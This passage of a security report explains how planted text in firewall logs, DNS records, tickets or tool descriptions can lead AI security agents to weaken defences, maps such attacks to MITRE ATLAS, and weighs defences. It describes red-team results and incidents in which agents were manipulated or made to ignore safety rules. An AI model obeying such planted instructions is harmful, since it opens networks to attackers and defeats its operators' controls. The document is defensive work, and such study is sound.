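Tenet told Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry about its findings in June. It says that everything fixable was fixed before the talk, and that the vendors accept they cannot solve the underlying problem on their side. The articles by SC Media, SecurityWeek and Coker quote no reply from any of the three vendors, so this is Tenet's version of their position. SC Media reports that Sentry added a content filter after hearing from Tenet on 3 June, while Callahan (2026) writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Both can be true, since a filter may catch known attack texts while agents continue to act on error reports.

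The vendors have a reasonable case. If Cloudflare dropped the User-Agent header from its logs, analysts would lose evidence, and Cloudflare does not control which agent a customer connects. But it could recommend a set-up in which the agent that reads the logs cannot change DNS. Tenet has an interest too, because it sells protection against rogue agents, and the 9 in 10 result would be more convincing if somebody else repeated the test.

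### What attackers have done so far

The best-known figure for real attacks comes from CrowdStrike. In a February 2026 post announcing its annual report, the company wrote that adversaries had exploited generative AI tools "at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts. A reader could easily take this to mean that attackers had manipulated AI agents at those organizations through the data the agents read.

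The full report instead describes an attack in August 2025. An unknown attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a tool for building software, to a public library. When a programmer installed one, its code looked for AI command-line tools on the same computer, such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

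These were therefore programmers' assistants, not security tools. The attacker's code was already running on each computer before it sent any prompt, so it didn't need to deceive an agent to get in. CrowdStrike counts the customers that ran the code but doesn't say at how many of them an AI tool produced the commands. The case shows that criminals will use whatever AI tool they find on a victim's machine, so an intruder who reaches a server might also use a security agent running there.

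CrowdStrike's report also mentions a case in which attackers hid a prompt in a phishing email to confuse the AI security tool that sorted incoming mail. They wanted to get the message past the filter, not to change a setting. CrowdStrike adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale.

The closest real attacks are more recent. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 Mandiant responded to incidents involving a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP, which stole credentials for AI services. The group's methods included prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. Help Net Security does not say whether the scanners followed the injected instructions, or whether they could do anything beyond reporting their findings. A scanner that only reports could still help an attacker by marking a malicious package as safe.

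Other recent cases involve attacks on AI systems more broadly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes how a group linked to North Korea put a malicious package into software for building AI agents. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* covers a campaign that the security company Symantec recorded with a decoy system. An attacking agent searched for AI systems that their owners had left open to the internet, got them to ignore their safety rules, and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker sent instructions directly to those systems, so the attack did not require a defender's agent to read planted data.

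### How common lateral movement is in the published cases

Brodt and colleagues found lateral movement through AI agents in 8 of 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026, though that figure may make it look more routine than it is. They use "promptware" to mean text designed to make an AI application behave like malware, and divide such an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, lateral movement and the final objective. They sorted 36 published incidents and studies by the stages each one reached.

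| Period | Cases | Reached four or more stages | Included lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

The 21 cases are all those from that period, including six that reached only two or three stages. Eight of the 15 longer attacks involved lateral movement, and none of the six shorter ones did. The 21 in the paper's abstract is a different count: at least 21 attacks from all years reached four or more stages.

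Neither share measures how often lateral movement happens in practice, because the researchers chose prominent cases, and an attack that spreads between systems is more likely to become prominent. The paper describes at least five of the eight as demonstrations, while its example of a real financial loss involved no lateral movement. In that case, a thief stole $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet just by writing to Freysa, the AI agent that ran it.

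The paper's definition of lateral movement is also broader than MITRE ATT&CK's, which requires the attacker to enter and control a remote system. Brodt and colleagues include movement between applications on one device. For example, they count a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate other apps and household devices. Such an attack can do harm, but it is weak evidence about how an intruder would move through a company's network.

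One of the eight resembles a firewall change more closely than Ghostjacking does. In August 2025, untrusted content led Devin, an AI programming agent, to expose a service to outsiders. This opened a network path, as a bad firewall rule would, but from the agent's own working environment rather than on a company-wide firewall.

CrowdStrike's annual report, Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's findings from September 2026, and the 36 cases include no confirmed real attack in which an outsider got a defender's agent to change a firewall rule or an allow-list. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a company might record the change as a mistake by the agent or by whoever configured it.

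## Map the attack to MITRE ATLAS

An investigator who has traced a firewall change back to an outsider's text can use ATLAS, a catalogue published by the US non-profit MITRE, to describe the attack to other defenders. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. To map an attack, an investigator splits it into steps and matches each one to a catalogue entry. Most of the work is deciding which entries the evidence supports.

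### How ATLAS is organised

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics, which are aims an attacker may have at a given step, and about 100 techniques for achieving them. Fourteen of the tactics, such as Persistence and Exfiltration, have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, apply only to attacks on AI. Some techniques have sub-techniques, marked by a suffix. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form. The catalogue also has mitigations for particular techniques, and case studies that describe incidents and research demonstrations as sequences of techniques.

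One technique can serve several tactics. AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers attackers who use their access to an agent to invoke its tools. MITRE lists it under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, so an investigator who records only the technique ID leaves out what the attacker was trying to achieve.

The part of ATLAS that covers agents is new. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, and exactly 14 such entries in the ATLAS data file have a creation date of 30 September 2025. MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic four weeks later. AML.T0053 dates from 2023, but MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists its earlier name as LLM Plugin Compromise. A mapping should therefore state which version of ATLAS it uses, because one made in the summer of 2025 could not have included the Lateral Movement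 tactic even if the attacker had moved laterally.

### What the maturity labels grade

Each technique has one of three maturity labels: Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The labels grade the evidence that attackers can use or have used the technique, not the harm it does. Among the three entries for poisoned tools, malicious behaviour hidden in a tool's code is Realized, and MITRE cites the copy of the Postmark email server that criminals published in 2025. Hostile instructions in a tool's description are Demonstrated, and MITRE cites work by security researchers. Hostile text in a tool's responses is only Feasible, and MITRE cites a protocol specification and general security guidance.

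The maturity label is a poor guide to severity, as two other entries show. LLM Prompt Crafting, which means writing the hostile text, is labelled Realized, while Machine Compromise, which can give an attacker complete control of a computer, is labelled Demonstrated. A team that worked through the catalogue in order of maturity would therefore address prompt crafting before machine compromise.

AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, covers hostile text in data that an agent's tool retrieves. MITRE marks its maturity as Feasible, which seems to be behind the public evidence. AI assistants at real companies had already acted on Tenet's false error reports by June 2026, and MITRE last revised the entry on 31 July. A defender who used MITRE's maturity filter to hide Feasible techniques would miss this one.

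Some labels are also hard to reconcile with each other. AML.T0053 is labelled Demonstrated, but AML.T0101, Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, is labelled Realized, and destroying data through an agent's tool requires invoking the tool. MITRE probably grades each entry separately. The "Demonstrated" label on AML.T0053 is a reason for the example company to take the technique seriously, but it isn't evidence that attackers have never used it.

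### The example attack, step by step

Suppose the attacker at 203.0.113.7 sends the example company's website a request that the firewall blocks. The User-Agent header contains a note that the address belongs to an approved scanner. The agent reads the firewall's alert, adds the address to the allow-list and closes the alert. The attacker then uses a flaw in the website's search form to run commands on the web server, and logs in to the customer database from there.

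| Event | Tactic | Technique | Reason | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blocked request leaves a note in the firewall's log | Initial Access | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | A public website accepts text from anyone, and the log carries it to the agent | The original log entry, with the full header |
| The model follows the note | Execution | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | The instruction came through data, not from a user | The model's full context, and repeat runs with the note removed |
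| The agent adds the address to the allow-list | Privilege Escalation; in ATT&CK, Defense Impairment | AML.T0053, paired with ATT&CK's T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall | Someone without an account gets an administrator's action, which removes a restriction | The tool call and its arguments, and the firewall's own record of the change |
| The agent closes the alert | Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 | The attacker again benefits from the agent's rights | The alert's history and the reason the agent gave |
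| The attacker runs commands on the web server | Initial Access (ATT&CK) | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application | The website has an ordinary software flaw | The server's own logs, since the firewall no longer inspects these requests |
| The attacker logs in to the database | Lateral Movement (ATT&CK) | Depends on how the attacker logs in | The attacker controls one system and enters another | Login and connection records from the database |

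The definition of AML.T0093 includes any public-facing application that accepts text, though MITRE's examples are email, shared documents and service desks, not firewall logs. The first event also fits AML.T0099. MITRE notes that an act can fall under both entries when the text arrives through the victim's own public application. AML.T0093 is more useful here because it identifies where the text got in.

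The second event needs the most evidence. A copy of the header proves that somebody sent the note, and a copy of the model's context proves that the model received it. To show that the note caused the tool call, the investigator has to replay the alert with and without the note. If the company never stored the context, the log still supports AML.T0093, but the investigator can only infer from timing and content that the injection succeeded.

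AML.T0051.002, Triggered, may also fit this event. It covers injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The alert starts the example agent, and the attacker may have chosen a request that was sure to raise one. The definitions don't prevent an investigator from recording both sub-techniques, but the indirect form is the safer choice when nobody knows whether the attacker meant to trigger the agent.

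Privilege Escalation suits the third event better than Execution. MITRE defines Execution as techniques that result in the attacker's code running, and an allow-list entry doesn't run any code. The description of AML.T0053 also mentions attackers gaining access to tools they otherwise couldn't use, as happens here.

An ordinary audit may miss this. Glexia, a security company that annotates ATT&CK entries, advises leaders to check that firewall changes are logged, reviewed and tied to accountable administrators. The example company's log would pass the logging and accountability checks, since it names the agent's service account and the account has an owner. The change would still look routine, because the firewall has no record of the note that prompted it.

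The closed alert is hard to map. The attacker wants it closed to avoid detection, but MITRE does not list AML.T0053 under Defense Evasion, the ATLAS tactic for avoiding detection. MITRE does list Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) there, and that technique may suit a case in which planted text leads the model to label an attack harmless. An investigator who uses AML.T0015 should still record the tool call, because a false verdict that closes the alert is a bigger problem than one that an analyst catches.

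### Techniques the example does not support

Each extra technique in the mapping can lead responders to look for something that may not have happened. Entries that mention agents would therefore each need a further fact about the attack to justify including them.

| Technique | Fact that would justify it |
|---|---|
| AML.T0012, Valid Accounts | The attacker obtained the agent's key and signed in with it |
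| AML.T0073, Impersonation | The note claimed to come from a particular colleague or supplier |
| AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | The attacker's text entered the agent's memory or a continuing conversation |
| AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | Somebody changed the agent's own prompt, tools or approval settings |
| AML.T0098, AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | The attacker used the agent's tools to look for passwords or keys |
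| AML.T0108, AI Agent (as a command channel) | The agent kept collecting and carrying out new orders from the attacker |

If the agent repeats the attacker's claim in a note and reads that note in a later session, this is a borderline case of context poisoning. The example agent stores its notes in the alert system, not in its own memory, so AML.T0099 fits better. A product that presents old notes to the model as part of one continuing conversation would be closer to AML.T0080.001 (Thread).

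The technique that applies to stolen credentials depends on how the attacker found them. AML.T0055, Unsecured Credentials, covers searching a compromised system for badly stored credentials. It fits Tenet's Datadog demonstration if the malicious package found the cloud credentials stored that way on the engineer's machine. AML.T0098 would apply if planted text had made the agent search a document store or mailbox for passwords.

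The command-channel entry requires more than one successful instruction. The demonstration in which ChatGPT kept returning to an attacker's page for new instructions would qualify. The example agent would not, because it obeys a single note and the attacker would have to plant more text to send it another instruction.

### Poisoned data and poisoned tools

On 31 July 2026 MITRE rewrote its entry on poisoned tools, AML.T0110, and divided it into three sub-techniques. The revised entry excludes hostile data that a benign tool "faithfully retrieves"; such data belongs under AML.T0099 or indirect prompt injection.

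Suppose the example agent looks up the address 203.0.113.7 and receives text saying that it belongs to an approved scanner.

| What happened | Technique |
|---|---|
| The attacker wrote the text in a DNS record, and the lookup tool reported it accurately | AML.T0099 |
| The tool's description told the model to trust the address | AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions |
| The tool's code changed the allow-list while appearing only to look up an address | AML.T0110.001, Implementation |
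| The DNS record was clean, but whoever controlled the tool inserted the text into its answer | AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response |

An investigator can tell these apart by querying DNS directly and comparing the result with the tool's answer. If the same text comes back, the tool probably reported the record accurately. A clean record is weaker evidence against the tool, because the attacker may have edited the record since, or may give different answers to different people. The best evidence is a copy of the DNS server's answer from the time of the lookup, kept outside the tool.

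The company's response depends on which technique was used. After AML.T0099, it can keep the tool but has to stop trusting that source. After any form of AML.T0110, it has to disconnect the tool and review everything the tool has returned or done. A poisoned implementation is especially hard to spot because the attack can work without the model following a hostile instruction. The model's tool call may be an ordinary request to look up an address, so the investigator has to examine the tool's code and its effects on other systems.

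Tenet's attack on Sentry fits AML.T0099 better than Runtime Response. The coding agent Cursor used Sentry's agent, Seer, as a tool. Runtime Response requires a malicious or compromised tool that deliberately returns the text, but nobody had altered Seer. AML.T0099 is still an imperfect match because Seer presented an outsider's claim as its own conclusion instead of relaying the data faithfully. The mapping records a separate indirect injection for each agent.

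### Opening a path and using it

MITRE describes ATLAS's Lateral Movement tactic, AML.TA0015, as gaining access to and control of other systems or components in an AI environment. It adds that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than standard users. A broad reading of the tactic covers the allow-list change, because the attacker controls the firewall through the agent. But under that reading, nearly every coerced tool call would count as lateral movement, and a company could not tell from the mapping whether the attacker had reached another system.

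Keeping the firewall change separate from the later intrusion is more useful. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2025), an older ATT&CK entry on network firewalls, states that changing a firewall may enable lateral movement that would otherwise be blocked. MITRE's *Disable or Modify System Firewall* gives the example of Medusa Group, ransomware operators who changed firewall rules to allow remote desktop connections and used those connections to move between machines. The rule change made this movement possible, but it would have existed even if nobody had connected.

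If the example agent had opened a firewall rule to the 40 internal servers, the investigator would need a record of a successful connection from 203.0.113.7 before claiming lateral movement. Many firewalls log refused traffic more fully than permitted traffic, so that record may exist only on the servers. A connection alone may only be a scan, but a login or an executed command shows that the attacker gained some control.

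Whether ATT&CK or ATLAS fits a step depends on the systems involved. The attacker's step from the web server to the database involves no AI, so ATT&CK's Lateral Movement tactic fits it better. If planted text had directed an agent to run the attacker's commands on another server, AML.T0053 under ATLAS's Lateral Movement would fit, because the attacker would have reached that server through the agent.

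ATLAS has few techniques that describe text spreading between agents. Its Lateral Movement tactic includes only three techniques: phishing, agent tool invocation and the use of stolen tokens or similar material. LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) covers text that makes a model repeat that text in its output, as the Morris II worm did. MITRE describes such text as able to propagate to other models but lists the technique only under Persistence, so an analyst who searched only Lateral Movement would miss it.

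### No entry for weakening a defence through an agent

None of ATLAS's techniques for agents is specifically about getting an agent to weaken an organisation's defences. AML.T0053 covers the tool call but treats a firewall change like any other use of a tool. Several other entries come close:

- AML.T0081 includes switching off security settings, but they are the agent's own settings, such as a requirement for human approval. The company's firewall is not part of the agent's configuration.
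- AML.T0107, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, covers attacks that disable or get around security software by using a programming error in it. The planted note needs no such error, since the firewall carries out a valid request.
- AML.T0110.001 mentions weakening security controls, but only through a tool whose code the attacker has altered.
- AML.T0112.000, Local AI Agent, includes changes to system configuration by an agent running on the machine that the attacker takes over. The example agent changes a separate firewall and leaves its own machine alone.
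- AML.T0101 could cover an agent that permanently deletes a log feed. It would not cover one that adds an entry to an allow-list, because this destroys nothing.

When a company compares incidents, an agent that sends an unwanted calendar invitation and one that opens a firewall can both appear as AML.T0053. Adding an ATT&CK technique for the effect distinguishes the two.

The current ATT&CK number for firewall changes is T1686. MITRE's *Disable or Modify System Firewall* covers host and network firewalls, and includes changes to rules or policies that remove restrictions on traffic. An entry that exempts an address from a web application firewall's inspection fits this reasonably well. There are sub-techniques for cloud firewalls (T1686.001), network devices (T1686.002) and Windows computers (T1686.003), but the example company should use the parent number unless it knows which kind of firewall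 it has.

The table pairs AML.T0053 with the nearest ATT&CK technique for several coerced changes.

| Coerced change | Nearest ATT&CK technique | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule, or a firewall's allow-list | T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall | Well |
| Cloud security group | T1686.001, Cloud Firewall | Well |
| Log source switched off, or a detection rule disabled | T1685, Disable or Modify Tool | Well |
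| Address added to a detection rule's exceptions | T1685 | Partly, since the rule still works for every other address |
| One alert closed | None | The detection tool worked, and the agent discarded its result |
| DNS record, as in Ghostjacking | Not T1686 | The change redirects traffic but leaves the firewall alone |

Pairing AML.T0053 with T1686 is a convention for describing both halves of the event. T1686 was written for intruders who have gained enough privileges to tamper with a firewall themselves, but in the example only the agent has those privileges. If T1686 were listed alone, investigators could go looking for a stolen administrator account.

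### Which number to use

Many guides and detection rules still contain older ATT&CK numbers. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2020) lists firewall changes as T1562.004, under the tactic Defense Evasion. Version 19 of ATT&CK split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes Stealth as covering attacks in which security tools keep running but fail to notice the attacker, and Defense Impairment as covering attempts to disrupt the tools themselves. The same release removed T1562, and Glexia's copy of ATT&CK shows T1686 as the replacement for T1562.004.

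ATT&CK version 20 is dated 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists no revoked techniques in the Enterprise section, which covers company networks, so T1686 should still be valid. The section has five more techniques than in April, and MITRE describes some of the additions as AI-focused. Anyone making a new mapping should check whether one of them describes a coerced agent more directly than the pairing does.

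ATLAS does not fully reflect ATT&CK's split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS version 2026.07 still has a Defense Evasion tactic, which links to ATT&CK's TA0005. Cymulate, a company that sells security testing, lists TA0005 as Stealth and TA0112 as Defense Impairment in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Software that follows the ATLAS link could therefore file a disabled firewall under Stealth instead of Defense Impairment.

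The data file also contains a few wrong cross-references. The entry on using stolen session cookies cites AML.T0103 for the theft, but that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent, and the correct number is AML.T0113. An investigator should record each technique's name, number and catalogue version together, so a reader can spot a mistake in any of them.

### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to investigate OpenClaw, the AI assistant in which Kerkhofs found the log-poisoning flaw. The team mapped patterns and behaviours to the catalogue, drew the flow of the attack, and looked for "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". This goes further than the example table, which follows only one attack, because comparing several can show where a single control would interrupt most of them.

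The same method works for the example company. A hostile note could reach its agent through a web request, a customer's ticket or a tool description. The first two routes involve AML.T0093 and the third involves AML.T0110.000, but all three need the agent to call the allow-list tool (AML.T0053) to add an entry. A check on that call therefore applies wherever the note came from, whereas a filter on the User-Agent header would miss a note in a ticket.

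Two attacks avoid this chokepoint. A tool with a poisoned implementation can change the allow-list during a seemingly harmless address lookup. An attacker can also provoke the agent into blocking an address that many mobile customers share. This second attack passes through a tool call, but a check for signs of injection would find nothing because the attack needs no planted instruction. Whether AML.T0053 applies is also debatable, since its definition assumes that the attacker has some access to the agent.

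A security agent may not have the same chokepoints as OpenClaw. OpenClaw users can add tools from a public registry, and ATLAS's entry on publishing poisoned tools lists that registry as a place where attackers may distribute them. The example agent has only six tools, all chosen by its administrators, so poisoned tools probably account for less of its risk and hostile logs for more. The company can use MITRE's method, but it has to draw its own attack flow.

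### What a mapping cannot measure

A mapping is a good starting point for tests. For AML.T0053, MITRE suggests that testers try to make the agent select unauthorised tools, supply unsafe arguments, exceed the user's privileges or chain tools into harmful actions. The example company can turn each into a trial against its simulated allow-list. MITRE is also preparing ready-made attack simulations. In May, it reported that the first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets the tester choose the model (MITRE, 2026). A security agent would need its own version because, unlike a chatbot, it can close alerts and change the firewall.

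A mapping does not prove that a company's defences work. A company could mark AML.T0051.001 as covered because it has a filter that blocks text telling the model to ignore its instructions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, that kind of text never changed a label, whereas forged authority often did, so the filter would be blocking the attacks that were least likely to succeed.

Counting covered techniques can also rank two companies in the wrong order. Suppose an attack needs three techniques in sequence (the rates in this example are invented). The first company has a control for each technique, and each control stops half of the attempts that reach it. Its coverage is 100%, but if the controls fail independently, $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of attacks get through. The second company has one control, at the tool call, which stops 99% of attempts. It covers one technique in three, but only 1% of attacks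 get through. If the first company's controls all miss the same plausible wording, more than 12.5% of attacks will get through there.

A mapping also doesn't show how likely an attack is. ATLAS doesn't record how often attackers use a technique, and its maturity labels don't indicate frequency, because a single real incident may be enough to make a technique Realized. MITRE advises testing teams to prioritise attacks "according to likelihood and severity of impact to the system", which leaves the company to judge both. For the example agent, the success rates from its own tests help estimate likelihood, and the list of privileged actions shows how severe each attack could be.

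## Limit what the agent can do without approval

The example company now knows which coerced tool calls would hurt it most, and its tests give some idea of how likely each one is. It still has to decide which calls the agent may make without approval. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, specialists from the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) write that "the model is never the control".

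Some controls work whatever the model does. If the company removes a tool, hostile text in a log cannot make the agent use it. Input filters are much weaker because they usually rely on another model to recognise the hostile text. The company should therefore start with the controls that depend least on a model, and use the weaker ones for the remaining risk.

### Remove the tools the agent can do without

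The example agent triages alerts about web requests. That job rarely requires a change to the rules protecting 40 internal servers, so the company could remove the firewall tool and revoke the account's permission to make such changes. This eliminates the worst case in its ranking but adds some manual work. Shah similarly argues that a debugging agent that can only read logs cannot give an attacker more privileges, however misleading the logs are.

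General-purpose tools are the most important ones to remove. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of work by the company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents the team broke usually had at least one of four faults: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its outbound connections, or it could read secrets in plain text.

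NVIDIA warns that a list of permitted commands offers limited protection. Programming agents routinely install packages and run test suites, but either action can run code an attacker supplied. An agent that can only write files may also be dangerous, because another program may later run a settings file the agent has changed.

Removing a tool also changes little if the agent's verdict can still start a playbook that does the same thing.

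### Narrow the tools that remain

A tool can accept a narrower range of requests than the system behind it. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes "sealed" tools. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few fixed fields. A separate program holds the credential, builds the network request, sends it only to approved destinations and returns the parsed result. Planted text therefore cannot make the model reveal the credential, which it never sees, or redirect the request to an attacker's server.

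This arrangement is less flexible, because somebody has to define every integration in advance. McKerchar also found no single project that provides all of it. He suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive integrations.

For the example company, a sealed allow-list tool would accept one address and a reason. MITRE's ATLAS lists this kind of restriction as mitigation AML.M0028, AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration.

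NVIDIA's tests show why a company needs several such limits. Where strict rules blocked outbound connections, the testers had to work through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still persuade some agents to reveal secrets in the chat. Only keeping the secrets out of the agents' reach would have prevented this.

Narrow permissions do not determine whether a particular change is proper. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which specific actions are authorised.

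### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to see whether an agent combines too many powers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

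An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Meta requires supervision for it, through human approval or another reliable check.

The example agent has A, B and C. Without C, it would investigate and recommend changes, and people would make them. Without A, it would act only on requests from administrators and on records that outsiders cannot write to. Removing B makes sense for a test environment, but a security agent needs access to security systems to do its work.

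In their guidance, SANS and AWS warn against a similar combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication, which are the conditions for stealing data. An agent with no outbound connection would avoid this combination but could still open a firewall. Meta's version suits a security agent better because it covers any change of state.

The rule has a gap when one session hands work to another. Meta lets an agent restart with a fresh context, but this gives little protection if the new session starts by reading a note that the old one copied from an attacker. Overnight triage is background work that human approval would disrupt, and Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to such work. It also acknowledges that people may approve requests blindly.

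### Separate the model that reads from the model that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that work towards this, and the table applies each one to the example company.

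| Pattern | How it could work in the SOC | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an analyst's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing, unless the analyst pastes it into the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads the alert | Change values in those calls, such as an address |
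| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each log entry and returns only yes or no | Change the answer for its own entry |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads the logs without tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Corrupt values and affect which branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes an analyst's pasted text once the model has turned it into a search | Affect that search |

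These designs make an agent less useful. In a case study of an assistant that manages files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that fixed commands lose most of the benefit of a model's flexible searching. They add that an agent may struggle to commit to a plan when each command depends on the result of the last. This is a serious problem in triage, where an analyst often chooses the next search based on what the last one found.

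CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and applies security rules at each tool call.

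For the example agent, the program might read the alert, have the quarantined model decide whether the request looks like an attack, and escalate or close the alert. A planted note about an approved scanner cannot trigger an allow-list call, because the program doesn't contain one. But the note can still make the quarantined model answer "harmless", and the interpreter will close the alert.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A false cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's website. CaMeL would therefore protect the example company's allow-list far better than its alert queue. An extra rule could forbid the agent from closing alerts based on untrusted text, but nearly every triage decision depends on such text.

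### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where several agents share the work. On a benchmark with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

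A company that uses a strong model might question that trade-off, because without CaMeL the attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of trials against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. However, the 0% may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks rather than the model's resistance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that large adaptive tests have broken every leading model tested. CaMeL's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model to recognise new attacks, and this benchmark gives little idea of how much that helps.

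The attacks that still succeeded all used the handover between agents. One agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent's privileged model treated that text as a trusted request. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but the success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. A company that adds a response agent to its triage agent would need the same separation, even if both agents use CaMeL.

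Other tests also found that these restrictions made agents substantially less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own design and Progent, a system that applies privilege rules to tool calls, each completed 59. The paper proposes a competing design, and adapting CaMeL to the test may have affected CaMeL's score. In Foerster and colleagues' tests of agents that control a computer, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

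Few companies can buy this protection ready-made. McKerchar (2026) found no production-grade version of CaMeL and no mainstream agent harness that had adopted it. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced a related design, FIDES, as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. GitHub's command-line assistant also has experimental support, but only for some tools.

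The FIDES framework labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted. Once untrusted content enters the context, FIDES either blocks any tool that the developer has set to refuse such content or asks a person to approve the call. MITRE lists a similar measure as AML.M0030, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data.

A triage agent usually starts by reading an outsider's text, so the rest of its run would count as untrusted. Requiring approval for every allow-list change is probably right, but requiring it for every closed alert would return most of the work to analysts. FIDES treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted by default, so if a developer forgets to label the log reader, the agent loses its protection against text that outsiders put in the logs.

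### Check each tool call in a policy engine

A policy engine is ordinary software that permits or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. In their guidance, SANS and AWS call having the engine refuse calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable software. McKerchar recommends running Cedar in log-only mode first, so a company can see what its rules would block before they interrupt any work.

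Shah suggests approving reads automatically, requiring a person's approval for writes, and blocking permission changes and arbitrary commands. Shah expects this to prevent most of the LogJack attacks, but did not test it as a complete defence.

The SANS and AWS guidance allows low-impact actions to run unattended when confidence is high. That is risky if the confidence score comes from the model, because planted text that changes the verdict may also raise the score. The engine should base its decision on facts the attacker cannot write, such as the alert's severity or the machine involved.

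Most engines judge one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Their rules for a SOC require approval before the agent isolates a machine, blocks an address or disables an account. They also forbid blocking an address taken from untrusted text. The system caught all seven unsafe plans in a constructed test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test confirms that the method works but does not measure how often a real SOC would benefit.

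### Ask a person, and show the source

A person has to decide any request that neither the rules nor a trustworthy record can settle. ATLAS lists this mitigation as AML.M0029, Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions.

Approval must come from outside the agent's control. McKerchar recommends tying it to a passkey, a credential on the approver's own device unlocked with a fingerprint or similar check. Each approval covers one specific request, and the agent cannot reuse it. A chat message with a unique code is a simpler way to start. McKerchar applies the same rule to changes to the agent's tools, credentials and network permissions.

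A fingerprint proves that somebody approved the request, but not that they understood it. The approver needs the original text and a label showing who could have written it. An agent's summary is a poor substitute because planted text can corrupt it as easily as the agent's decision. For example, an approver might believe "The security team approved this scanner" if they couldn't see that the sentence came from the User-Agent header of a blocked request.

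### Filter what the model reads

Filters look for hostile instructions before the model acts on them. In LogJack, Shah ran 32 planted texts through several commercial and open-source filters.

| Filter | Planted texts caught |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
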